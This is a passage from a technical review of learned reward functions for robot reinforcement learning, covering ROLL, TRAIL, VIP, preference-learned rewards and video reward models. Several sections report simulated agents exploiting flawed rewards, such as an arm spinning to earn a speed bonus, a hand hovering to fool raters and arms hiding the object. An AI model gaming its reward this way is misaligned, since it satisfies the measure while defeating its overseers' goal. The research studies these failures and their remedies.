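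Their own method, ROLL, removes the robot from the image before computing the reward. The system first collects 2,000 images of the robot moving at random in an otherwise empty scene. Since nothing else moves, software can label the robot's pixels automatically by detecting changes from a fixed background, and a network learns to recognise the robot from those labels. Once an object is on the table, the system subtracts the background and the robot, leaving only the object's pixels. A second autoencoder reduces these to a code of six numbers, and the reward is the negative squared distance between the codes for the current and goal images. The policy still receives the whole scene as input because it needs the position of the robot's arm.

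ROLL brought the object closer to its goal than Skew-Fit did on four of the five tasks, and learned much faster on those four. On door opening, their final performance was about the same.

To check the rewards themselves, the researchers compared a set of images with a single goal image for each task. They plotted the distance between each image's code and the goal image's code against the object's true distance from its goal. Distances from the object-only encoder followed the true distance much more closely in all five tasks. The whole-image encoder could give quite different scores to images with the object equally far from its goal. The arm is the most likely cause, since the background was fixed, though an encoder can also distort distances in other ways. The plots cover only half of the two-way test, because they show how the score changes with the object while the arm varies freely,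 but nobody held the object still and moved only the arm.

The plots show that the object-only reward was also more accurate on the door task, but it didn't produce a better final policy. Wang and colleagues don't explain why. A door probably fills more of the picture than a puck, and the arm has to move with the door to pull it open, so matching the whole picture may still get the door to the right angle. A reward that partly tracks the arm can be good enough when the arm's goal position and the object's goal position are hard to reach separately.

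Besides using a different reward from Skew-Fit, ROLL describes goals to the policy by the object code alone, samples practice goals from object codes, and adds a memory for hidden objects. The researchers therefore removed parts of the system one at a time on the hurdle task where the arm most often blocks the camera's view. When they put the whole-image encoder back but kept the memory, the policy could not learn the task, so the memory is not the main reason for ROLL's success. But the swap changed both the reward and the description of goals, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

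On the open table, the baseline, Skew-Fit, did slightly worse with six numbers in its code than with four, so the problem was probably not that the code was too small to record the puck. These experiments were all in simulation because pandemic restrictions kept the team out of the laboratory. On real images, they demonstrated only the step that isolates the object.

### Removing the arm can also remove the object

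When the arm passes between the camera and the puck, as it often does during pushing, deleting the arm's pixels leaves an empty picture. The object code and the reward then contain no information about where the puck is.

ROLL handles this with a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier frames. A puck moves smoothly and usually disappears for only a few frames, so its recent path is a good guide to where it is now. To train the network, the researchers took sequences of object images, erased half of the object's pixels in one randomly chosen frame, and penalised any difference between the codes for the damaged and original sequences. They call this penalty the matching loss.

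They tested the repair by erasing 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame. They then searched a collection of undamaged frames for the one whose code was closest to the damaged frame's, and measured how far the puck in that match was from its true position in the damaged frame.

| System | Average error in the puck's position |
| --- | --- |
| Object encoder without memory | 3.1 cm |
| Memory without the matching loss | 2.2 cm |
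| Memory with the matching loss | about 1 cm |

The corridors in the hurdle task are about 6 cm wide, so an error of 3.1 cm is about half the width of a corridor. Training results followed the same order. Without either the memory or the matching loss, the policy learned very poorly, and with the memory alone it learned more slowly and much less consistently than with both. However, the test erased pixels in only one frame, and an estimate based on earlier frames should get worse the longer the arm hides the object.

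A masked reward can also encourage the arm to hide the object. In the pixel illustration, once the arm is ignored, the penalty for a puck in the wrong place is 80 points, with 40 for its current position and 40 for the empty goal position. If the arm moves in front of the puck, the first 40 points disappear, so the penalty halves although the puck hasn't moved. This resembles the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object to fool human raters, but here there is no rater, and the loophole comes from the attempt to ignore the arm.

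Hu and colleagues recognised this risk in their own masked measure. They didn't observe the behaviour, and they explain that their planner searched thoroughly enough to find the real solution, which scores even better. A weaker search might stop at the halfway point. Adding a second camera is a simple precaution, and it raised successes in their simulated pick-and-place task from 8 to 14 out of 20.

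### Why a discriminator changes what it looks at

Rewards from a discriminator need no goal picture, but they have a different problem, which grows as the agent gets better. If D(s) is the probability it assigns to an image s having come from the expert, training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(s))]$$

The first term is highest when D is close to 1 on the expert's images, and the second when D is close to 0 on the agent's. The agent's reward is again −log(1 − D(s)). The best possible discriminator outputs p_E / (p_E + p_A), where p_E and p_A are how often the image appears in the expert's and the agent's data.

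Suppose the task is to lift a cube, and the cube is in the air in 60% of the expert's images. Suppose also that the expert's gripper is light and the agent's is dark. The next table, another invented example, shows how well a discriminator could distinguish the expert's images from the agent's using only the cube.

| Agent's images with the cube in the air | Accuracy from the cube alone | Extra reward for an image with the cube in the air | Accuracy from the gripper's colour |
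| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 77.5% | 2.21 | 100% |
| 30% | 65% | 0.65 | 100% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

At first, the cube helps the discriminator tell the agent's images from the expert's, and a discriminator that relies on it gives the agent a strong incentive to lift. As the agent improves, its images resemble the expert's more closely, and the cube becomes less useful. By the last row, the cube no longer helps separate the two sets of images, but the colour still works as well as it did at the start. The discriminator is trained only to separate the two sets, so it relies more and more on the colour.

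Even if both grippers were the same colour, the extra reward would fall to zero in the last row. The reward for lifting would return if the agent started dropping the cube, because the agent would become distinguishable again. When the colours differ, the discriminator can already classify every image by colour, so training does not push it back to using the cube. It assigns all the agent's images a value close to 0, and the agent gets almost no reward whatever it does.

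This failure differs slightly from the one in the hurdle tasks, although both rewards depend on a feature of the agent. When a reward tracks the arm's position, the agent can exploit it by moving the arm to a rewarded position, so it learns the wrong behaviour. The agent can't change its gripper's colour, so it learns nothing from a reward that tracks colour.

### TRAIL: a recoloured gripper and two extra blocks

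*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this drift with two kinds of simulated robot arm. People demonstrated each task 100 times by remote control. An agent scored 1 point for each step on which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode. Agents trained with a discriminator never received these points, which were used only for evaluation.

The researchers proposed two remedies. The first, early stopping, ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so the agent's data rarely includes successful moments. This keeps the agent near the first row of the table above, where the cube is still a good clue for the discriminator.

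The second remedy uses images that show no task behaviour. In the first ten frames of an episode, the robot hasn't yet done anything useful, so any difference between the expert's early frames and the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. The researchers call these two groups of frames constraining sets. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, which pushes it to stop using the features that distinguished them. The designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features in advance. The method that combines both remedies is called TRAIL.

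In one experiment, the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's, as might happen when a real robot wears with use. This difference made the system with only early stopping worse at lifting a cube, while TRAIL solved the task and scored higher than the human demonstrations. The gripper's colour is a feature of the agent, so the result is direct evidence that a discriminator's reward can follow the agent's appearance.

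In another, the robots looked the same but two extra blocks lay on the table. The scores below are approximate averages of the best results in the first 12 hours of training. Augmentation means randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the images shown to the discriminator.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift a cube | Early stopping alone | 165 | 115 |
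| Lift a cube | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a cube with two extra blocks | Early stopping alone | 30 | 5 |
| Lift a cube with two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The constraining sets made little difference on the plain task once the images were augmented. The sets raised the score from 30 to 180 when two irrelevant blocks were on the table. But they didn't work alone, since TRAIL scored only 10 without augmentation.

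Żołna and colleagues traced the failure to memorisation. The 100 demonstrations contain only 100 starting arrangements of the blocks, few enough that the discriminator could learn them all. When the researchers started the agent's training episodes from those same arrangements, the blocks no longer distinguished expert from agent, and the system with early stopping alone did much better. They also tested the discriminators on 25 new demonstrations. Without constraining sets, the discriminator gave values near 1 to the demonstrations it had trained on and below 0.5 to the new ones, so it misclassified new expert behaviour as the agent's. TRAIL's discriminator gave similar values to both. Together, the two checks strongly support the memorisation explanation, because the first removes the suspected clue and the second changes it.

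But the extra blocks are part of the scene, separate from both the robot and the cube it has to lift. The study's largest measured effect is therefore about irrelevant features in general, and only the result with the recoloured gripper is about the agent.

The constraining sets would also do little about an arm that reaches the goal without its puck. They can remove differences that are visible before the task begins, such as colour, lighting or the initial layout. But the expert's arm and the agent's arm are both in their starting positions in those frames, so the discriminator isn't penalised for relying on where the arm ends up. Later frames would show where it ends up, but they also show the task itself, which may be why performance gradually declined when the researchers used more than 20 early frames. They also tried frames from a robot moving at random in both settings. These worked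 about as well but have the same limitation, since random movement puts the arm in similar places in both sets.

Another experiment tested how well agents could learn from a completely misled discriminator. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to every expert image and 0 to every agent image. On the plain lifting task, agents still reached about half of TRAIL's final score, because the training data included the human demonstrations, whose reward of 1 still reinforced the right behaviour. With the extra blocks, average scores stayed below 5.

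Ovinnikov and Buhmann later tried a more general remedy, a penalty on any discriminator whose best settings differ between groups of demonstrations. On a simulated four-legged robot, one version raised the average true reward from about 2,160 to 4,290, close to the expert's 4,300, although results varied widely between runs. The tests used joint readings and coordinates instead of images. The walking tasks also had no object to move, so they can't show whether the penalty would make a learned reward track a puck instead of an arm.

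### Encoders trained on other people's videos

The autoencoders and discriminators of 2019 and 2020 were small networks trained on a few thousand images or a hundred demonstrations of one task. Researchers have since used encoders trained on large collections of unrelated pictures and videos. This training data includes many objects and no particular robot, so the encoders might be less likely to track the arm.

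Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this directly in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. They trained an encoder called VIP on about 72,000 first-person clips of people doing everyday tasks. The training objective makes the distance between a frame's code and the final frame's code reflect how many steps remain. They then kept the encoder fixed and rewarded a simulated robot for each reduction in distance to a goal image, on 12 kitchen tasks seen from three camera angles. They compared VIP with several existing encoders by computing the same reward with each. One of these, R3M, had been trained on the same videos with a different objective.

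The experiments separately measured how far the robot and the object were from their poses in the goal image. If a reward tracked only the arm, the robot's error should fall while the object's stayed high. With VIP, both errors fell fairly reliably across tasks and cameras. With several of the other encoders, the robot's error rose on average, so tracking the arm can't fully explain why those rewards failed.

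Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to local peaks in the reward that are unrelated to progress. When they gave the planner more candidate actions at each step, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, but the strongest alternatives often did worse, evidently because a more thorough search found the false peaks more often.

This evidence is a limited test of what the reward tracks. The errors measure where planning led and don't show how the score changes when only the arm or only the object moves. They are also averages, which could hide individual tasks where the reward followed the arm. Each goal picture was the last frame of a demonstration, when the arm had just finished the task, so an arm that matched the picture was usually in a sensible place for the task.

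The researchers also compared VIP's reward with the hand-written reward for the same tasks and found a high correlation on 8 of the 12 from at least one camera angle, with R² as high as 0.95. This doesn't show whether VIP's reward tracks the arm or the object, because the hand-written reward also gives credit for the robot's pose and for approaching the object. A reward that tracked mainly the arm could correlate with it quite well. Running the two-way test in the simulator could show which one VIP's reward mainly tracks.

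### What has replaced these methods

Many newer systems for general-purpose robot rewards use a large pretrained encoder and train a further model to estimate progress, whereas earlier ones usually measured plain distance to a goal picture or trained a discriminator from scratch. *ReWiND* (2025) takes codes from an unchanged image encoder, DINOv2, chosen for how well it represents objects, and trains a small network to turn a video and a written instruction into a progress score. Only the first frame carries a marker of its position in the video, because if every frame had one, the network could estimate progress from the marker alone. *Robometer* (2026), a more recent video reward model, estimates both progress and success for each frame.

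Developers often judge these rewards by whether the score rises smoothly during a successful recording. *SRPO* (2025) reports that progress estimates based on pixels, or on the general-purpose encoder ImageBind, went up and down during tasks such as putting a cup in a microwave. Its own estimate, based on codes for entire recordings, rose more steadily, and the paper concludes that rewards should reflect "world progress rather than simple perceptual similarity". A smooth curve is weak evidence that a reward reflects world progress, because a reward that tracked only the arm could rise just as steadily during a successful recording.

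Other work continues ROLL's approach of isolating the object, while some methods paint the agent out of the video. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use modern object detectors to mark the target's pixels in each frame, which removes the need for an empty scene and a fixed background. Their reward grows with the fraction f of the image that the target fills:

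$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10f}} - 1$$

The reward is about 0.05 when the target fills 1% of the image and about 0.46 when it fills 10%. The formula assumes the camera is mounted on the robot, so the target looks larger as the robot approaches.

The reward depends on where the robot is, even though this calculation uses no pixels of the robot. It rises when the arm moves towards a stationary object. That is correct for reaching an object, the task the reward was designed for. If the task were to push the object somewhere, the same reward would rise when the arm approached the object without moving it.

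## Controlled experiments with rewards learned from preferences over robot behaviour

In the image experiments, the arm had an advantage because it filled more of the picture than the object did. Tien and colleagues showed in simulation that rewards learned from comparisons can follow the arm even when the model reads no images, only a short list of exact measurements that contains everything the true reward depends on. The spinning arm mentioned earlier is one of their three main cases.

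### Three tasks with a known true reward

In the simplest task, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In another, a robot has to feed a patient pieces of food from a spoon, and in the third, a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

To get runs of varying quality, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and then had it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, in steps of 20 percentage points. For each task, 324 runs gave 52,326 pairs, and the researchers used the true reward to label the better run in each pair without errors. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

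| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can also fail because training didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The failing policy scored higher than the successful one in reaching (45.0 to 3.4), feeding (277 to 124) and scratching (16.6 to 10.3), so more training on the same reward would not have helped.

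The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in only 33% of runs, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the better policy scored far higher on the learned reward (816 to 191), so the problem was in the policy's training. The true reward was probably easy to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received directly as an input.

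Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs of the same kind raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. The average true reward in reaching fell from −13.3 to −42.7, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

### How a small weight on joint speed made the arm spin

The learned reward for reaching gave joint speed a small positive weight, because speed went slightly with success in the training runs.

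This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the learned reward at each step is −d + 0.05v, where d is the distance to the target and v is the joint speed.

| Behaviour | Distance d | Speed v | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the target | 0.1 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Folds its arm | 1 | 2 | −0.90 |
| Folds its arm and spins | 1 | 40 | 1.00 |

Among the training runs, which resemble the top two rows, speed accounts for 0.05 of a gap of 0.95. The weight on speed is wrong, but it rarely changes which run wins a comparison, so testing on the held-out pairs doesn't reveal the error. An agent can vary its speed much more than the training runs suggest. Above a speed of 21, spinning earns more reward than reaching, and the agent can keep raising its reward by spinning faster.

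The real network behaved similarly. It correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a spinning folded arm higher than either. It also wrongly rewarded a larger offset between fingertip and target along one axis, and it rewarded torque at one joint where the true reward penalises it. It penalised torque at the joint that caused the spinning, but the reward for speed evidently outweighed the penalty.

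### Scratching and feeding

The scratching robot's learned reward gave too much weight to the commands sent to the last two of the arm's seven joints. The trained robot turned the end of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. Joint commands are agent features, but they belong in the reward because the true reward penalises large actions. The learned reward was instead higher for commands in one direction.

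Scratching is hard to recognise from the raw measurements. The tool has to touch the right area, the contact point has to move a minimum distance between touches, and the force has to stay under a limit. Each measurement matters only in combination with the others, whereas a joint command can have a simpler correlation with success throughout a run. Tien and colleagues suspect this is why the network relied on the simpler cues.

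Their results fit that explanation. The robot still failed to scratch with more data, larger networks, error-free labels or irrelevant inputs removed. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully improved performance drastically, although the existing inputs already contained that information in a less convenient form. So including the object's state in the input is not always enough, because the network must also be able to learn what that state means for the task.

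The feeding error was of a different kind. Nearly every training run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is −30 cm at the start, 0 at the mouth and +10 cm behind the head, a higher number almost always meant a spoon closer to the mouth in those runs. The network therefore learned to reward higher numbers instead of numbers closer to zero, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward used the right measurement in the wrong way, so this case is evidence about poor coverage in the data more than about tracking the agent. The scratching reward had the same error in one direction, and it also relied on the joint commands.

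### Irrelevant inputs

In the reaching task, the network received 13 numbers, 8 of which (the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates) have no direct effect on the true reward. Tien and colleagues removed these inputs step by step and retrained. The policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number of these inputs left in, and removing all of them improved it drastically. The task and labelling method stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that access to the irrelevant inputs caused much of the failure. In the feeding task, removing such inputs didn't help, which is expected when the main error involves an input that the reward needs.

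Inputs can hurt performance even when they are unrelated to success. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to the inputs of simulated walking and balancing robots. In one running task, this increased the input from 17 numbers to 171. Performance fell as the share of noise rose, and it fell further when the added numbers imitated the distributions of the real measurements.

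Their remedy keeps only 20% of the connections from the inputs into each network. At regular intervals, training deletes the weakest fifth of these and adds new ones where they would reduce the error fastest, so the connections concentrate on useful inputs. This improved final performance in all 15 combinations of task and learning method. The researchers applied the remedy to both the reward model and the policy's networks. Applying it to only one of the two worked significantly worse, so a flawed reward was only part of the problem. The remedy may also be less effective against joint speed, because joint speed does help predict the labels.

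### Imperfect raters and larger networks

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One made more mistakes when two runs were close in quality, one gave too little weight to the early part of a run, one refused to choose when both runs were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The learned rewards stayed accurate on held-out pairs, but the policies got much worse. The rater who struggled with close pairs mislabelled under 3% of them, and in one test more data from this rater seemed to make the policy worse.

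The rater who skipped pairs in which both runs were poor is the most informative case, because skipping removes comparisons without adding wrong labels. The resulting reward model was at least as accurate on held-out pairs as one trained with a flawless rater, but the policy trained on it did far worse. An agent produces mostly poor runs early in training, so it may need the comparisons that this rater skipped.

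Validation accuracy was a poor predictor of policy performance in these experiments. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

Making the reward network larger had no consistent effect. On the feeding task with the largest dataset, performance improved steadily as the network grew. On the reaching task, performance rose at first and then dropped below that of the smallest network. By one measure of distance between rewards, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the trained policy's behaviour.

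### Hiding the food

Tien and colleagues ran the experiment that most closely matches the failure in this report. They removed the inputs that described the food (the task object), such as how much had reached the mouth or fallen on the floor, while the preference labels still depended on the food.

| Feeding policy | Success | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward, food observed | 97.3% | 126 |
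| Learned reward, food not observed | 4.0% | −121 |
| True reward, food not observed by the policy | 99.0% | 129 |

The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. The reward model no longer received information about the object, and it gave more weight to the spoon's position, one joint angle and two of the joint commands. It was fitted to the raters' choices using only the remaining inputs, many of which described the robot.

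The last row shows that a policy can learn to feed someone without measuring the food, provided its reward depends on the food. If engineers must choose, they may therefore gain more by giving a sensor's readings to the reward model than to the policy.

The 97.3% in this experiment is far above the main experiment's 60.3%, although both rewards had the state of the food as an input. Network size may explain the difference, since larger networks helped in this task. Either way, the main feeding result depends more on details of the training set-up than the reaching and scratching results seem to.

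### Penalties and fresh comparisons

All these policies ended up in situations unlike the training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for going there. They trained a discriminator to tell the training data from behaviour produced under the learned reward, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the reward. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and performance got even worse. The discriminator did not change while the new policy trained, so the agent could avoid the penalty by learning behaviour that the discriminator wrongly classed as familiar.

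Penalties of this kind can work when the discriminator keeps learning. *Correlated Proxies* retrained it alongside the policy and penalised departures from a reference policy, which has to be reasonably good for the method to work. In a simulated insulin-dosing task with a flawed reward, the median true reward was −599,000 without a penalty, −72,600 for the reference policy and −47,600 with the best penalty. Retraining the discriminator plausibly explains why this result was better than that of Tien and colleagues, but the tasks, rewards and reference behaviour also differed, so nobody has isolated its effect.

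Another remedy is to collect new comparisons that include the agent's latest behaviour, so that someone who sees the arm spin can say that it is worse than reaching. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. After each round of training, they took ten runs from the current policy, paired them with each other and with older runs, labelled every pair using the true reward, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model was still accurate on held-out pairs, but the policy still performed poorly.

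This result is surprising because such comparisons should correct the weight on speed. Fifty rounds add 500 runs, more than the 324 in the largest original dataset, so a shortage of examples seems an unlikely explanation. However, each update was short and may have left the reward model or the policy too little time to recover from its earlier training.

Even when repeated comparisons produce a good policy, the learned reward may be wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah while an agent trained on them, then froze each reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. Giving the original agent more training between comparisons improved its own running but made the new agents worse, probably because a well-trained agent produces mostly good runs, so the raters' comparisons contain little information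 about how to get from bad running to good.

One experiment used a small grid world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in one of them. New agents trained on a single learned reward had erratic results, some close to zero. When new agents were trained on the average of five reward models, all of them did at least as well as the original agent. The five models tended to make different mistakes about the room that the data rarely covered, so averaging reduced the false peaks in the learned reward. Averaging would help less with a mistake that all five shared, such as the same positive weight on joint speed.

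### A glass of water as a misleading cue

In a follow-up, *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied offline preference learning, in which raters judge only existing runs and the agent can't produce new ones. They built six grid-world tasks called Confusing Minigrid, each with a misleading cue.

In three of the tasks, the agent has to reach a goal square while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. On successful runs the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so calm water is correlated with success. Calm water is an agent feature because it shows only that the agent is standing still, so an agent rewarded for it can stop anywhere. The cues in the other tasks are features of the scene: the goal's usual location, the yellow colour of most keys, and the wall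 that usually contains the right door. Each of these cues held in 90% of training scenes but was unreliable in testing.

At most 10% of the recorded runs had low returns, to imitate settings where failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare in the data. This makes the cue harder to expose, because the agent rarely stops in the wrong place.

IMPEC gets more information out of each question to the rater. Its reward model stores a range of plausible values for each weight, so the system can estimate how much the model would learn from ranking a particular run. The system picks the run with the highest estimate and asks the rater to compare it with runs already on a ranked list until its place is clear. It can then infer how the new run compares with every other run on the list. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the rater doesn't have to compare A with C. A full list of 30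 runs without ties yields 435 comparisons.

IMPEC and the standard method used the same total number of questions, 300 or 600 depending on the task. The table gives average true returns over five seeds. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an advantage this large if IMPEC were no better.

| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
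| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal in new places | Usual location | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Yellow colour | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Upper wall | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The averages combine seeds in which the reward model learned the real goal with seeds in which it learned the cue and the agent failed. In a separate test with 25 seeds, the standard method failed 6 times and IMPEC twice (p = 0.08). IMPEC also failed 6 times when the researchers removed the ranked list and kept only the choice of informative comparisons. The ranking therefore seems to matter, but the evidence is weak because there were so few failures.

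The standard method also improved with more data. It still sometimes failed with 900 comparisons and matched IMPEC's consistency only at 1,500, five times the total number of questions used by IMPEC. This fits the theoretical point that two features can be separated if they are imperfectly correlated in the data, but that doing so takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues kept the rate of wrong answers low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it. A wrong answer during ranking misplaces a run, and every comparison inferred from its position may then also be wrong.

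### From simulated raters to real robots

Tien and colleagues could trace the failures to the learned reward because they knew the true reward and could change one part of the set-up at a time. Tien's and Chen's teams also both let the agent explore freely with the learned reward held constant, which can reveal errors that tests limited to recorded data miss. For example, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced every reward in several standard datasets with zero, and many algorithms still performed surprisingly well, particularly when the data came from experts.

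The results are less informative about how often such failures happen in practice. All the labels came from formulas, and a person watching an arm whirl might object for reasons the formulas leave out. The reward networks in the main experiments of Tien and colleagues were also small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and between 13 and 42 numbers as input. A larger model pretrained on other data might start with better assumptions about what matters.

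Richer inputs, however, can make the problem worse. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested this with a robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often the learned reward still scored the better run higher after the swap.

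| Task | Measurements, one task | Images, one task | Images, four tasks | Images, four tasks, with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up | 54.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 98.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 83.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 86.7% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

Before the swap, all of these accuracies were at least 83%. With images, the reward for pulling was always right before the swap and almost always wrong after it, so it must have relied almost entirely on colour. Colour is a property of the cube, not the robot, but a learned reward could wrongly rely on the robot's arm in the same way.

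Training on four tasks together helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. The last column adds a short reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison and trains the model to account for the preference using the part of its encoding that matches the reason. In the version that read measurements, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on picking up from 54.0% to 78.3%. However, the reasons were also synthetic and always correct. A person might say they prefer a run because the arm moved smoothly, and the same method would then tie the reward more closely to the arm.

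## Tests of general-purpose robot reward models on real video

The simulated rewards for reaching, feeding and scratching each covered a single task. Newer reward models take a camera video and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and a single model can score hundreds of tasks. No formula gives the true reward for a real tabletop, so researchers compare the scores with human judgements. These comparisons can show that a model scores failed attempts too highly, but usually not whether it does so because it tracks the arm instead of the object.

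### How developers make progress rewards

The cheapest label is elapsed time. If a robot starts a task at time t₀ and finishes it at t_S, the frame at time t gets the label

$$y_t = \frac{t - t_0}{t_S - t_0}$$

The frame halfway through a video gets a label of 0.5, whatever has happened by then. Training only on such labels gives a model no examples of a run going wrong. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event2Reward* that a robot that is still learning often stalls or undoes some of its progress, and that the model may then reward the actions that caused the setback.

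Public robot datasets contain few failures, so developers often make their own from successful videos by playing a stretch backwards, repeating frames or cutting the video short. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) cuts videos short and also swaps the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a partial success when the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf.

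None of these edits separates the arm's movement from the object's. In a reversed or shortened video of a push, the arm and the puck retreat or stop together, so the ratio between their movements stays fixed, as in the two-feature example. A new instruction changes what counts as success but doesn't change either movement. The edits never produce the most useful comparison in that example, a full arm movement with a stationary puck.

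Other developers skip training and prompt an existing vision-language model. GVL shuffles a video's frames and asks the model what percentage of the task is complete in each, so that it can't just count upwards. TOPReward asks whether the task is complete and uses the probability the model assigns to the answer "true" as the score. Zhang and colleagues treat such scores as a rough semantic guide, not a calibrated measure of progress.

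The remaining approach is to fine-tune a vision-language model on labelled runs. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to score a whole run from 1 to 5. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people mark the frames where each subtask ends, then spread progress labels evenly between those marks. Their model compares two moments and predicts what share of the remaining task the robot completed between them, or what share of its earlier progress it lost. A move from 0.4 to 0.7 counts as 0.5, because the robot covered half of the remaining 0.6. The labels are tied to real events at the marks, but between marks they still depend on elapsed time.

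### What a frame-order score measures

Developers often report value-order correlation, a rank correlation between a model's progress estimates and the true order of the frames. It is 1 when every later frame scores higher, about 0 when the scores are unrelated to the order, and −1 when every later frame scores lower. Researchers usually compute it on successful expert videos, which need no further labels.

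In six evenly spaced frames of a push, the arm might approach the puck during the first three and push it during the last three. A reward that tracks only the arm rises in every frame and gets a perfect 1.00. A reward that tracks only the puck gets 0.94 because it correctly stays constant over the first three frames. If the arm makes the same movement but misses the puck, the arm's reward still gets 1.00, while the puck's reward never changes and so has no correlation with frame order.

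Any score that rises with time passes the frame-order test, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared this test with a more demanding one. They filmed 54 runs, half of them failures, of a two-armed robot doing 14 tasks. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well each method's final scores ranked the runs by outcome. Their method, D&A, describes the video before assessing it.

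| Method | Frame order | Ranking of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Robometer | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| D&A | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| RoboReward | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| TOPReward | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GVL | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Direct prompting scores highest on frame order but is clearly worse than D&A at telling successes from failures. The two methods with the lowest frame-order scores are also the worst at ranking outcomes, so these scores can be used to identify a weak model but not to distinguish between good ones, at least on this small benchmark.

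### Three models against human rankings

Tian and colleagues used RoboArena, a benchmark in which human evaluators run several robot policies on the same task from similar starting positions and score each run from 0 to 100. They took every pair of runs with different human scores and calculated the fraction of pairs that a reward model ranked in the same order as the evaluators, where guessing would give 0.50.

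They tested GVL running on GPT-5, the fine-tuned model from Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which they trained on expert demonstrations and synthetic failures. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of the pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% on using tools.

Tan and colleagues reported average frame-order scores of 0.94 to 0.96 for their best model and 0.12 to 0.20 for GVL. In the human comparison, however, all three models were within five points of one another on pick-and-place. The two teams may have run GVL on different underlying models, but a much higher frame-order score apparently doesn't guarantee much closer agreement with people.

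Some of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues scored each run. They added up the model's rewards over every step, so a robot that gets near the goal early and then fails can score higher than one that succeeds late. The reward at the last step alone might have matched people's judgments more often.

The rewards also rose during visible failures. In one video, recorded on the team's own robot, two hands lift a lid and knock it into a bowl, despite an instruction to avoid the bowl. In another, nuts spill outside the plate during pouring. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models give too much weight to signs of progress that only correlate with success in their training data.

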